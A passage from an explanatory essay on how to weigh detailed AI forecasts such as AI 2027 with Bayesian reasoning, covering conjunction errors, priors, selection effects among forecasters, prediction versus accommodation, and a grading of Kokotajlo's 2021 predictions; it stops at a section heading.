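| Professionals: suspension of diplomatic relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (an invasion of Poland) |
| Professionals: a 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% | 0.36% (a dramatic rise in oil prices) |

All of these figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The professionals judged a diplomatic break more than three times as likely when they read a story about how one could happen.

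In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, advised people who read futurists to notice how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. One of his readers objected that the forecasters who read about Poland could reasonably have given a higher probability, because they had learned of a way for relations to break down that the other forecasters may not have considered.

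This objection is partly right. If 0.47% was a sound estimate for an invasion and a suspension, then a suspension by any route had to be at least that likely, and 0.14% was too low. Either the story made the first estimate too high or a lack of imagination made the second too low, and we can't tell which from the experiment. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

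Tetlock found a similar problem among experts, which he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In exercises, specialists imagined in detail what might happen to Canada and Japan in the future. The more scenarios they worked through, the more probable many of these seemed, until the probabilities added up to more than 100%. The open-minded experts, who usually forecast better, were especially prone to this because they could imagine how almost anything might happen.

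The error is easy to catch if someone writes all the numbers down. Suppose an expert gives three rival futures 60%, 30% and 10%, then imagines the last two in detail and raises them to 45% and 30%. The total is now 135%, so at least one figure has to come down. According to Collins, in *Better forecasting*, forecasters whom a later project trained to develop scenarios also learned to make their probabilities add up to 100%, explore their assumptions and consider best and worst cases.

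A reader of *AI 2027* can similarly write down how likely they think it is that AI will automate most AI research by 2030, by any route. If that probability is lower than the one they give the scenario's particular route, one of the two is wrong. Knowing about the bias isn't enough for them to work out which one to change, or by how much.

### Attention a story hasn't earned

A reader can also go wrong before estimating anything, by debating whether one story could happen without first asking why that story is worth considering over others. According to *Amount of evidence*, a short entry on the AI Alignment Forum, an improbable hypothesis needs evidence even to single it out from its many competitors. Suppose there are a million equally detailed stories about the next three years, and we have no reason to favour any of them. Bringing one of them to even odds would take about twenty independent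 pieces of evidence, each of which doubled its odds.

A blogger who reviewed *AI 2027* thought it was written sincerely, but that OpenAI, Kokotajlo's former employer, had strong financial reasons to spread any fact or argument that made fast progress look likely. The blogger argued that people who had heard those arguments for years would find the scenario natural. A researcher who knew Kokotajlo replied that Kokotajlo had held broadly similar views before joining OpenAI, and had later been willing to sacrifice millions of dollars in equity on principle.

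Even if the blogger is right about OpenAI's influence, that shows only that the story's popularity is poor evidence that it is true. A reader who found the story more credible because many people took it seriously should return to the credence they would have had otherwise. They have no reason to go lower, because a company can profit from a true claim.

Max Harms reviewed the AI 2027 scenario month by month in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. A commenter on the review argued that the more obvious a prediction is, the more useful it is. The commenter wanted predictions such as that people will use AI more, and thought that speculative claims, such as the President deferring to his advisers and to tech leaders, cast doubt on everything around them. The reply was that a claim can be both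 non-obvious and true, and that stating it can help other people see that it's true. The non-obvious parts of Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions, for example, were arguably useful.

Obvious predictions are useful for planning, because planners can rely on events that people of every worldview expect. But like other timid predictions, they provide almost no evidence about which worldview is right. The commenter also asked whether anyone would prepare differently if they knew a milestone was due in August 2026 instead of September. People probably wouldn't, but they might well prepare differently for a milestone in 2027 than for one in 2040.

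### A small number is not zero

A reader shouldn't give a scenario a probability of exactly zero, however strange it sounds, because prior odds of zero stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken." The rule also forbids a prior of 100% for anything that isn't a matter of logic, because no evidence could lower it.

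Few people would give a scenario a probability of exactly zero, but many will round a small probability down to zero. Marcus described his result as "indistinguishable from zero". That may be good enough for deciding what to do tomorrow, but not for updating. A hypothesis that starts at one in 26 billion would pass 50% after 22 independent hits, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, while one that starts at zero would stay there no matter how many hits followed.

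It's also very hard to justify a number as small as Marcus's. His calculation assumes that meeting one condition does nothing to make the others more likely. But if AI became excellent at AI research, it would presumably help to solve some of the remaining technical problems, which is the main idea of the scenario. Suppose the first condition has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have been met. The probability of all eight is then

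0.05 × 0.6⁷ ≈ 0.0014

or 0.14%, about 36 million times higher than before.

The 60% is invented, and some of the conditions may have little to do with the rest. Whether people would resist, for example, is largely a separate question. But a reader who thinks there is only a 1% chance that the linked calculation is the right one should still put the total at 0.0014% or more. That is about 360,000 times Marcus's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the original calculation was wrong. A reader therefore shouldn't be more certain of the original calculation's result than of the calculation itself.

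### The exact story and its relatives

The 11% in the ten-step example is the chance that all ten steps happen. If the steps are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least eight of them do. A reader who later found that eight of the events had happened and two had not would probably think the story had been a good guide to the future, although it was false as written.

This works only if the rest of the scenario can still happen when one step doesn't. Marcus and the blogger see *AI 2027* as a chain, in which one failed step stops everything that follows. Some of it does have that structure, since AI has to become good at AI research before it can speed that research up. Other events are more independent. For example, American companies can still automate their research if China never nationalises its AI industry.

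A scenario can still reach its outcome when one of its steps fails, if something else takes that step's place. In this scenario, AI systems begin to think in "neuralese", a form that people can't read. Marcus dismissed this as science fiction, and Harms considered it a major uncertainty. If that breakthrough doesn't come, another might have the same effect. Suppose that whenever one of our ten steps fails, there is a 50% chance that something else will replace it. Each step then has a 90% chance of either succeeding or being replaced, and the probability of reaching the end rises from 11% to 35%.

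A step that happens late is very different from one that never happens, because late events can still support the worldview behind the scenario. Marcus wrote that a late step would move the whole timeline back, and soon afterwards that the entire scenario fails if any single step doesn't happen.

Harms, like Lifland, thought the story was too normal and called it "unrealistically smooth." Wars, tariffs, scandals and new laws get in the way of big projects, and he thought such surprises could slow progress more than other surprises could speed it up. He predicted that the scenario would look too fast in hindsight, for reasons nobody could have named in advance.

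One reader replied that even the most likely story of a three-year plan should include something going wrong. Another answered with an example. Suppose there is an 80% chance of some obstacle, divided equally among eight obstacles. Each story with an obstacle then has a 10% chance. The story with no obstacle has a 20% chance, so it is the most likely single story even though it is probably false.

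A fair comparison of worldviews also requires scenarios with the same amount of detail. "Progress will be slower than that" is more probable than *AI 2027* largely because it covers thousands of different stories. A sceptic who named the companies, the months and the causes of the slowdown would also have a very improbable scenario.

For the same reason, critics earn little credit for predicting that the scenario's details will be wrong. A commenter on *My AI predictions for 2027* told its sceptical author that the details would probably be wrong even if AI progress was very fast. The author still deserves credit for writing down his own predictions, as Scott Alexander had hoped critics would.

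### How far ordinary evidence can take us

People who dismiss improbable claims may also underestimate how strong everyday evidence can be. In *Strong evidence is common*, AI alignment researcher Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. Before he spoke, the odds that a stranger was called Mark Xu were perhaps 1 to 1,000,000. Afterwards, he guesses, the other person would have bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's licence had that name on it. His answer was therefore evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20 million.

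The example of Mark Xu introducing himself by name shows that a one-in-a-million claim can be worth believing. But the prior was low only because a name is specific, like a winning lottery number. One reader commented that they would have been suspicious if he had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew. People seldom pretend to be Mark Xu, but they might well borrow a famous name as a joke.

Other readers pointed out limits to such evidence. Suppose one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence. Checking the man's licence would then raise the probability that he is Mark Xu from one in a million to nearly 99.9%, but no further, because an impostor would also pass. Hearing him give the same name to someone else also adds little, since whatever explained the first introduction probably explains the second.

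*Weak Evidence is Common*, a reply to Xu, concludes that we can often get strong evidence on questions with tiny priors and mostly honest sources, such as what someone's name is, but not on other questions. Only about 12% of people aren't overconfident, so concluding that someone isn't overconfident takes evidence of about 8 to 1. Asking them won't provide it, because an overconfident person may give the same answer.

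With a dated scenario, we usually have to ask both whether a predicted event happened and whether it supports the scenario's worldview. A company's announcement and a few photographs can make us almost certain that it has opened a giant datacenter, even if we thought this very unlikely a year earlier. Whether the datacenter supports the scenario's worldview is harder to settle, because if a rival worldview predicted it too, the opening may not favor either one.

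### How many hits it takes

A reader who finds *AI 2027* very implausible can still learn from its record. Their prior determines how much evidence they need. If *n* independent correct predictions each have a likelihood ratio of *k*, the scenario's worldview becomes more than 50% likely once *k*ⁿ is greater than the prior odds against it. The table uses *k* = 3.

| Prior | Credence after five hits | Hits needed to pass 50% | Credence at that point |
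|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 3 | 75% |
| 1% | 71% | 5 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 7 | 69% |
| 0.01% | 2.4% | 9 | 66% |
| One in a million | 0.02% | 13 | 61% |

A reader who initially gives the scenario a 0.01% chance needs only four more hits to be convinced than one who gives it 1%, a probability a hundred times higher. Readers can therefore start out very sceptical and still be persuaded, provided that they count the hits and that enough independent hits are possible.

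Real records include misses as well. Suppose that each prediction has a probability of 0.6 under the worldview and 0.2 under its rival, so that a hit triples the odds and a miss halves them. If the worldview is right, the odds grow by an average factor of

3^0.6 × 0.5^0.4 ≈ 1.47

per prediction. A reader at 1% would typically need about 12 predictions to reach even odds, and a reader at 0.01% about 24. There may not be 24 independent predictions to check before the events that matter most. A reader with such a low prior could follow the rule perfectly and still be convinced too late to do anything about it, so they should be sure that they have good reasons for the number.

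How strange a scenario sounds is a poor guide to its prior probability. Harms noted that when *AI 2027* came out, forecasts on two public sites, Metaculus and Manifold, put the most likely arrival of artificial general intelligence around the end of 2027, with a median of 2031. Their forecasters were less convinced that superintelligence would follow immediately. A reader could reasonably have disagreed with those forecasts, but would have needed an argument about AI to justify a prior of one in 10,000 for very fast progress.

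Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a probability of 0.8 under the worldview behind it and 0.5 under a rival. The whole story then has an 11% chance under the worldview and a 0.1% chance under the rival, so both sides should expect it to fail. But if all ten steps happen, the likelihood ratio is 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, and a reader who gave the worldview a 1% chance should raise that to 53%. The blogger's "mostly luck" is the better explanation only for readers who started below about 0.9%, or who thought the rival predicted the steps nearly as well.

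People who start out sceptical may not change their beliefs as much as Bayes' rule requires. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* summarises what Tetlock found when events surprised his experts. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas, changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount the rule prescribed. "Hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea, changed theirs by 19% of that amount, and in some exercises they moved in the wrong direction. Suppose a fox, a hedgehog and someone who follows the rule all start at 1% and see five hits, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the fox and the hedgehog update by those percentages each time, the person who follows the rule ends at 71%, the fox at 30% and the hedgehog at under 5%.

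Nobody has time to study every improbable scenario, and ignoring one is different from being certain that it's false. Someone who gives a worldview a 0.01% chance of being right can skip its supporting appendices and write down one or two events that it predicts and its rivals don't. If one of them happens, and it was 100 times more probable under the worldview than under its rivals, their credence rises to about 1%, which is still low but may be enough to justify reading the appendices.

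### Setting a prior after seeing the evidence

The discussion so far assumes that the reader had a prior before the evidence arrived. But many people will first hear of the worldview behind *AI 2027* because of something in the news, so they won't have given it any probability beforehand, not even 0.01%. Bayes' rule specifies how to revise a prior, but not how to choose one for a new idea.

In *Good if make prior after data instead of before*, the blogger dynomight argues that we sometimes have to look at the evidence before setting a prior. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that aliens are visiting Earth. The evidence includes pilots' reports and grainy videos of strange objects, but no clear pictures. This is hard to explain whether or not aliens are visiting. If it's equally improbable either way, we stay at 50%, which dynomight finds insane.

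The trouble is that "aliens" and "no aliens" each cover very different possibilities. Having seen the evidence, dynomight divides them further:

| Possibility | Prior | Does it fit the evidence? | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aliens, and people don't imagine evidence of them | 41% | No | about 0% |
| No aliens, and people do imagine it | 9% | Yes | about 90% |
| Aliens who leave obvious traces | 49% | No | about 0% |
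| Aliens who allow only blurry videos | 1% | Yes | about 10% |

The prior for aliens is still 50%, but the posterior is now 10%. Without seeing the evidence, the blogger would never have thought of aliens who permit only blurry videos. The proposed solution is to use the evidence to choose the categories, then give each one the probability we would have given it before seeing that evidence.

A critic replied that this gives up much of what makes Bayesian reasoning trustworthy. Someone who chooses a prior after seeing the data can hold inconsistent beliefs and accept bets that together are sure to lose money. They can also keep redrawing the categories until they get the answer they wanted, and a believer in aliens could draw up a different table. Dynomight answered that the method guards against this by letting the evidence influence only how we divide up the possibilities. The critic preferred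 to use one part of the data to come up with hypotheses and the rest to test them.

We can't avoid thinking of new hypotheses after surprising news, and it would be absurd to ignore a good one because we thought of it late. But nobody can check what we would have said beforehand, and people are bad at reconstructing it. Tetlock's experts often claimed to have given what happened a higher probability than they really had.

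Adjusting a prior after seeing the evidence can make the final estimate too high or too low, even if the reader then applies Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose a reader would have given the worldview a 1% chance before any of the news, and the news so far contains three independent hits, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. The combined ratio is 27, which should bring the reader to 21%. If the news has already made the idea feel normal, they may call their prior 10%, apply the same evidence again and end at 75%. If 21% strikes them as absurd, they may decide that their prior must have been 0.1% and end at 2.6%.

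The reader can limit the damage by relying on information that existed before the news. Marcus's list of late technologies is a start, although a fair list would also include technologies that arrived sooner than experts expected. Forecasts published at the time are another source, since nobody can revise them now. If the reader still can't settle on a prior, they can follow the critic's advice and split the evidence by date. They choose whatever credence seems reasonable today, assume it already reflects everything up to now, and update only on predictions that fall due from tomorrow. This loses some precision about the past but avoids counting any evidence twice.

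A reader can also reserve some probability for ideas they haven't thought of, for example by dividing 95% among the views they know and leaving 5% for "something else". When they meet a new worldview, they can give it 1% from that reserve without changing the relative odds of the others. But "something else" makes no predictions, so they can't calculate how much the reserve should grow when all the known views do badly. They can only take repeated surprises as a sign that it was too small.

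Someone who first reads *AI 2027* late may form their prior late too, but they still have one advantage over someone choosing between kinds of aliens. The aliens who allow only blurry videos fit the evidence because dynomight invented them to fit it. Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario in April 2025, so they couldn't adjust it to match what happened afterwards. The reader still has to ask how this scenario, out of all those that people wrote, came to their attention.

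## How much credit does a correct forecast deserve when many were made?

Kokotajlo was already known as a forecaster when *AI 2027* came out, because his 2021 scenario had been surprisingly accurate. But failed forecasts rarely make anyone famous, so the forecasters we hear about have probably been luckier than average, whether or not they are also more skilled.

### The winner of a large contest

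Suppose 1,024 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1,023 / 1,024)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.63

A newspaper then reports that somebody got all ten right. This was certain to happen if one of the entrants was a perfect forecaster, but it had a 63% chance of happening even if they were all tossing coins. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.63, or about 1.6, so a reader who gave a 10% chance to the contest including a perfect forecaster should raise that to about 15%.

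For the winner as an individual, the likelihood ratio is still 1,024, but it multiplies a much smaller prior. If there is a 10% chance that one of the 1,024 entrants is a perfect forecaster, any given entrant has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that person. Ten correct answers raise this to about 9%. A reader who first hears of the winner after the contest might mistakenly give her a prior chance of perhaps 10% and multiply those odds by 1,024, which gives 99%. That would be right only if the reader had picked her out before the contest.

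It helps to know how many winners there were. In this contest, the likelihood ratio for a perfect forecaster is simply the number of perfect scores. A single perfect score is what luck alone would produce on average, so it changes nothing. Three would triple the odds, and none would rule a perfect forecaster out. (The figure of 1.6 is for a reader who knows only that there was at least one.)

Testing the winner again is even more informative. Suppose the only winner has a 10% chance of being a perfect forecaster. If she answers ten new questions correctly, that chance rises to 99%. The full ratio of 1,024 applies this time because we chose her before she answered.

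### The mail-order prophet

In a well-known swindle, a man writes to 1,024 people, none of whom know about the other letters. He tells half of them that a share will rise this month and the other half that it will fall. The next month he writes only to the 512 who got the correct tip, and splits them the same way. After ten months, one person has received ten correct tips in a row, and he offers to sell her the eleventh.

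When the first letter arrived, the recipient had a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten correct tips if the sender was a swindler, and was certain to get them if the sender was a real prophet. The ten correct tips therefore favour the prophet by 1,024 to 1, even if she knows exactly how the swindle works. Someone who reads about her in the newspaper should hardly update, because the swindle was bound to produce one such recipient and the reader would have heard about whoever it was.

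The recipient's protection is her prior, which should be the chance that a letter like this comes from someone who can really predict share prices. That chance is small, because swindlers send letters by the thousand, while anyone with that ability could get rich without writing to strangers. If her prior is one in a million, ten correct tips raise the probability to only 0.1%. She would need twenty to reach even odds, and the swindler would have to start with about a million people to get one person that far. The more sceptical his targets are, the more letters he has to send for each person he convinces.

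A critic of Bayesian reasoning once described a version of this case on an online forum of its supporters and asked whether someone who had never heard of the swindle would have to believe in the prophet. Most replied that no adult is that naive. People know that strangers who promise them money usually have a hidden motive, so they should start out believing that "they are fooling me in some way I haven't worked out" is far more likely than "this is a real prophet". If some trick could produce correct tips every time, further tips would never make the prophet the likelier explanation. Others suggested a simple test, such as searching for people who had received similar letters. But they admitted that a sheltered five-year-old would probably fall for the swindle.

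The critic answered that all the protection then comes from what the recipient already knew, and that a scientist at the edge of knowledge may know nothing comparable. The debate ended without agreement. The critic was right about where the protection comes from, but any method of weighing evidence would have the same limitation. The most useful advice in the debate was to ask what process produced the observation, because a person who asks this will think of the letters that other people received.

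### Does it matter that the prediction came first?

A person can also get a perfect record by waiting until 2026 and then writing a story about 2022 to 2026. Nobody would call this good forecasting, but it is hard to say why, since the story would fit the facts at least as well as a real forecast. Philosophers call fitting a theory to known facts accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces a long dispute over whether prediction deserves more credit than accommodation.

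In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar". Whewell's claim is too strong, as the contest shows, because if enough people propose theories, at least one theory will match almost any given result by chance. But chance is a poor explanation for a surprising correct prediction when few people have tried to make one.

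Patrick Maher came up with the standard example in the modern debate. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 tosses in advance, including heads on the last, and gets the first 99 right. Both have endorsed the same sequence, but almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss.

Maher explained this by what we learn about each person's method. Suppose there are ten tosses instead of 99, and each person has a 1% chance of having a reliable way to predict the coin. After one person correctly predicts all ten tosses in advance, the chance that their method is reliable rises to 91%, and they have a 96% chance of being right about the eleventh. The person who watched first could have recited the results with or without a reliable method, so their chance of having one stays at 1%,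 and their chance of being right about the eleventh toss stays roughly even.

A forecast made in advance can't benefit from hindsight, but it can still be singled out afterward because it happened to be right. If a thousand people each predict ten coin tosses, at least one of them will probably get them all right. With 99 tosses, there would be almost no chance of anyone doing so, even if a trillion people tried.

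Marc Lange objected that timing doesn't itself matter, even here. Suppose the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, and both people say that the pattern will continue. We would now trust them about equally. On Lange's view, an irregular sequence looks like a set of unrelated claims, so the first 99 give no support to the next. When somebody predicts such a sequence correctly, we suspect that something we haven't noticed connects the tosses. The date of the prediction is evidence of that connection, and we don't need this evidence when we can see the connection ourselves, as we can when the tosses alternate.

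Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober reached a similar conclusion from statistics. Data contain random errors, and someone who fits a curve to all of the data may end up fitting the errors too, which makes the curve worse at predicting new data. This is called overfitting. One standard estimate of how well a model will predict, due to Hirotugu Akaike, is

log(probability of the data under the model's best-fitting curve) − number of adjustable parameters

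Suppose Annie builds a model with six adjustable parameters after seeing all the data, and it scores −20 for fit. Penny built hers with two parameters after seeing only some of the data, and it scores −22 for fit. Subtracting one point per parameter gives Annie's model −26 and Penny's −24, so Penny's should predict better. Anyone who can see both models can work this out without knowing who saw which data. When we can't see the models, the timing is useful because Penny's success with data she hadn't seen is evidence that she didn't overfit.

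Readers of scenarios are nearly always in this second position, because nobody can count the adjustable parameters in a forecaster's general sense of how AI will go. It therefore helps a lot to know that the forecaster wrote before the events.

Roger White compares a theorist to an archer, whose arrow in the bullseye is evidence of good aim only if nobody put it there by hand. Eric Barnes adds that a correct prediction supports the reasons a person had for making it. When chemists found the elements that Dmitri Mendeleev had predicted from his periodic table, they gained confidence in his background beliefs as well as in the table. Barnes also treats prediction as a matter of degree, so that the more firmly someone commits to a theory, the more its success counts.

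On the other side, John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some independent reason for it, and that this reason makes the hypothesis more credible. In his view, a mere guess gains nothing from having come first. Colin Howson made the point with prior probabilities. Suppose two general theories each start at 20%. One implies the result that researchers later observe. The other allows ten results equally, and its supporters adjust it to fit afterwards. The adjusted version had a prior of only 2%, so the first theory is now ten times as probable as the adjusted one, regardless of when each was proposed.

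Howson's arithmetic is correct, and it undermines the idea that evidence used in building a theory can never support it. Deborah Mayo's counterexample is the average test score of a class, which is certainly right even though it is built to fit the students' scores. But Mayo also discusses a study that found some strong correlations between aspects of infant training and later traits, after comparing so many of each that some correlations would look strong by chance. A researcher who picks out the strong correlations afterwards is doing what the newspaper did when it found the winner of the contest.

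The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Even opponents such as Robin Collins accept that knowing a theory predicted its data can tell us something about the theory. They deny only that whether the theory or the data came first is evidence in itself. White thinks prediction would keep a small advantage even for someone who had all the scientific community's evidence, because nobody fully knows how reliable our methods are. This remaining disagreement hardly matters for judging a scenario, because a reader knows far less than that about how its author reasoned.

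Finnur Dellsén points out that someone who has made a prediction has a motive to find that it came true, so data that a theory was built to fit are less likely to have been manipulated than data it predicted. Forecasters and their admirers have the same motive when they grade an old forecast.

### What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. He fully expected reality to diverge from the story soon.

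In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Clara Collier interviews Daniel Kokotajlo about how his predictions turned out. The table lists the main predictions and what happened.

| Year | What he predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots are fun to talk to but erratic, and hype builds | ChatGPT came out late in the year |
| 2023 | Hype becomes intense, and AI revenue repays training costs within about a year | OpenAI's revenue reached about $2 billion a year, and its models cost over $100 million to train |
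| 2024 | Models stop growing much, hype fades, the chip shortage eases, the US and China fight over chips, and AI propaganda spreads | Some larger models appeared, the shortage got worse, the US had restricted chip exports in 2022, and propaganda had much less visible effect |
| 2025 | AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, and companies run models for longer instead of enlarging them | An AI called Cicero did well at Diplomacy in 2022, and longer-running models and agents did arrive |
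| 2026 | AI assistants become useful and play video games with people, and the internet splits into ideological territories | Assistants became useful without the games, and the internet did not split that way |

In the most thorough grading, *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, Spicer (2025) picked out 35 predictions for the scenario's first three years and marked each one right, wrong or in between.

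| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(Spicer's own bottom row incorrectly adds up the last two columns as 8 and 6.) The share marked right fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. That is a good record for such a detailed story, though Alexander overstated it when he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", although he then listed some exceptions.

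Spicer also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5, and reported an average of 1.43 out of 2 for correctness and 3.37 for correctness multiplied by difficulty. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an average difficulty of about 2.4 for the predictions that earned credit. A difficulty of 2 means that experts already agreed, and 3 means speculative but on trend. So well-informed people in 2021 might have expected the typical success, though a few successes were bolder. All of the clear failures had a difficulty of at least 3.

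Spicer did this grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after talking to Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. One of the predictions that most impressed Spicer was that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but Collier listed it among the things that didn't happen. Another was that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Spicer first compared this with a model that had used about a fourteenth as many, then switched to a better match, Grok-2, when a reader suggested it. The reader may well have been right, but people are more likely to look for a better match when a forecast they admire seems to have missed.

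Kokotajlo's clearest failure was his forecast about propaganda. He had predicted that political groups would train AI to shift people's opinions, and that by 2026 most people would keep to one of four online territories, ruled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. He told Collier that he had basically missed this. In 2021, many technology companies seemed to be tilting online discussion to the left, and he had expected that to continue and provoke a backlash. Instead, the practice went out of fashion, and some of the companies changed sides. He also thought the effect might have been as large as he predicted without anyone noticing, but he can't get credit for an effect that nobody can detect.

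Kokotajlo also overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. He was right that AI agents would arrive around 2025, but he thought companies would train language models on games, when they used maths, coding and web research problems. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. Spicer noticed that his technical predictions were more accurate than his predictions about society, which is worth remembering when reading the political chapters of *AI 2027*.

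### Simple extrapolation where few were looking

When *AI 2027* came out, the commenter Thane (2025) asked Kokotajlo whether his success in 2021 came from unusual skill or from fairly basic extrapolation about something hardly anyone was watching. Kokotajlo replied that the best way he knows to make unusually good predictions is to pay attention to the right things before others do, and then extrapolate. He recalled that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him in 2021 that the scenario seemed about right. He later told jasmi.news that dozens of people could have written something as accurate, but were too busy with their jobs.

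This affects how much trust he has earned, because it changes whom we should compare him with. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% credence that Kokotajlo has exceptional foresight about AI, and thinks someone with such foresight would have had a 50% chance of a record this good. Someone who had never followed the field might have had a 0.5% chance. Using that person as the comparison gives a likelihood ratio of 100, which raises the reader's credence to 84%. A well-informed person who simply extended the trends might have had a 10% chance, which gives a ratio of 5 and raises the credence to only 21%. The record is a very good reason to listen to Kokotajlo rather than to people who dismissed AI without studying it, but a much weaker reason to prefer him to another expert.

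If he is right about the dozens of others, the record is also better evidence about their shared outlook than about him. Their advantage over everyone else has probably shrunk since then, because far more people now follow AI closely. Thane found *What 2026 Looks Like* surprisingly prescient, but thought *AI 2027* read like what well-informed people expected by default.

### How many others tried?

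The 2021 scenario grew out of an online workshop that AI Impacts held on 25 and 26 June that year. According to its announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021), Kokotajlo organised the workshop with Katja Grace, and participants were to write plausible future histories and criticise the implausible parts of each other's. Many wrote fiction instead of dated forecasts.

Some of the other stories are still available. One reader of the announcement posted a short one in which AI learns to mass-produce ideologies, small civil wars follow, and people forget how to do science. It has no dates, so nobody can grade it. Katja Grace's 2021 vignette is easier to check. It describes Pepi, a hand-sized disc that watches and listens to everything and makes helpful suggestions. In the story, people carry it around from 2025, and practically everyone gets one. No such device caught on in 2025.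 Hardly anyone cites the story today, which is usual for forecasts that don't come true, however thoughtful they were.

There is no full list of the scenarios people wrote, so we can't count how many failed. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes two small workshops and acknowledges that the project had no systematic way to choose an unbiased set of scenarios. Other people may have written scenarios and kept them private or shared them elsewhere, but the number of detailed, dated AI scenarios from 2021 was probably closer to ten than to a thousand. They take a lot of work. Kokotajlo spent about two months on his, working half-time. Even after *AI 2027* made the format famous, a contest for new scenarios attracted only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

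Having even ten writers makes a good record much weaker evidence of foresight. We still assume that a writer with exceptional foresight has a 50% chance of a record this good and an informed writer without it has a 10% chance. With only one writer, the likelihood ratio in favour of foresight is 5. With ten, if we would have heard about whichever did best, the chance of hearing about a record this good was 65% if none of them had foresight and 81% if one did. The ratio for the claim that one of them had foresight is therefore about 1.2.

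That calculation assumes that the writers succeed or fail independently. If the informed writers would all have told much the same story, their scenarios would have come true or failed together, and the ratio would stay near 5 however many informed writers there were. The ratio therefore depends partly on whether people at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with Kokotajlo in 2021. The evidence that they did is mostly his own memory of what they told him.

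A fair comparison of forecasters also has to include those who expected too much. Collier mentioned a remark on Twitter that the "crazy bullish futurists" had a better record on AI than the sensible moderates, and felt it was true. Kokotajlo agreed, but said that Dario Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected artificial general intelligence by now. He considers them a small minority compared with the people who dismissed the idea as science fiction. That may be true, but nobody has counted either group.

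In the scenario, Kokotajlo challenged anyone who held its errors against him to produce a story of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair demand, but almost nobody wrote a story that detailed in 2021, so the lack of a better one adds little to the evidence of his skill.

### From one scenario to the next

The summary of *AI 2027*, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario. When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his 2021 record should make her trust his later work, he said, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

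He told Thane that *AI 2027* might do better than the 2021 scenario because it looks fewer years ahead, but might do worse because it covers more technological change. The 2021 scenario covered the progression from programs that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, then to agents. *AI 2027* adds large organisations of AI agents, models that keep learning as they work, entirely new designs, and an intelligence explosion. He said it would be a huge achievement if *AI 2027* looked as accurate in 2029 as the 2021 scenario did in 2025.

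*AI 2027* also came from a different process. Five people worked on it full-time for more than half a year, over a hundred others commented on a draft, and Kokotajlo thinks the result was more cautious than his 2021 story. The extra scrutiny may well have removed mistakes, but his record as a lone author applies only partly to a team attempting a harder forecast.

A later note under the 2021 scenario shows how little its published chapters revealed about that target. Kokotajlo wrote that AI took over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. He suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to be more than twenty years away had still found the story up to 2026 about right. If so, readers with completely different expectations for 2027 found the same five years plausible and would have disagreed about the chapter he didn't publish.

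In the comparison with other experts, the record raised a reader's credence in Kokotajlo's exceptional foresight from 5% to 21%, a gain of 16 percentage points. Suppose the reader thinks an intelligence explosion is 30 points more likely if Kokotajlo has that foresight than if he doesn't. As a rough estimate, the reader's credence in an explosion should then rise by 0.16 × 0.30, or about 5 points. Someone who thinks Kokotajlo's skill is in extending trends, and that it stops working when the trends end, should use a much smaller figure than 30.

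Readers can learn more from a second round of predictions, as they could with the contest winner. Kokotajlo already stood out by reputation when he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, so nobody chose him because its predictions came true. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that progress on its measurable predictions for 2025 was roughly 65% of the pace in the story.

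## How have the dated predictions of AI 2027 fared?

As of December 2026, AI has generally progressed somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*, with two large exceptions. The leading companies earn more than the scenario predicted, and AI may be speeding up AI research more than it does at this point in the story. The possible research speedup matters more for the worldview behind the scenario, but it's also harder to measure.

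### Measuring the pace

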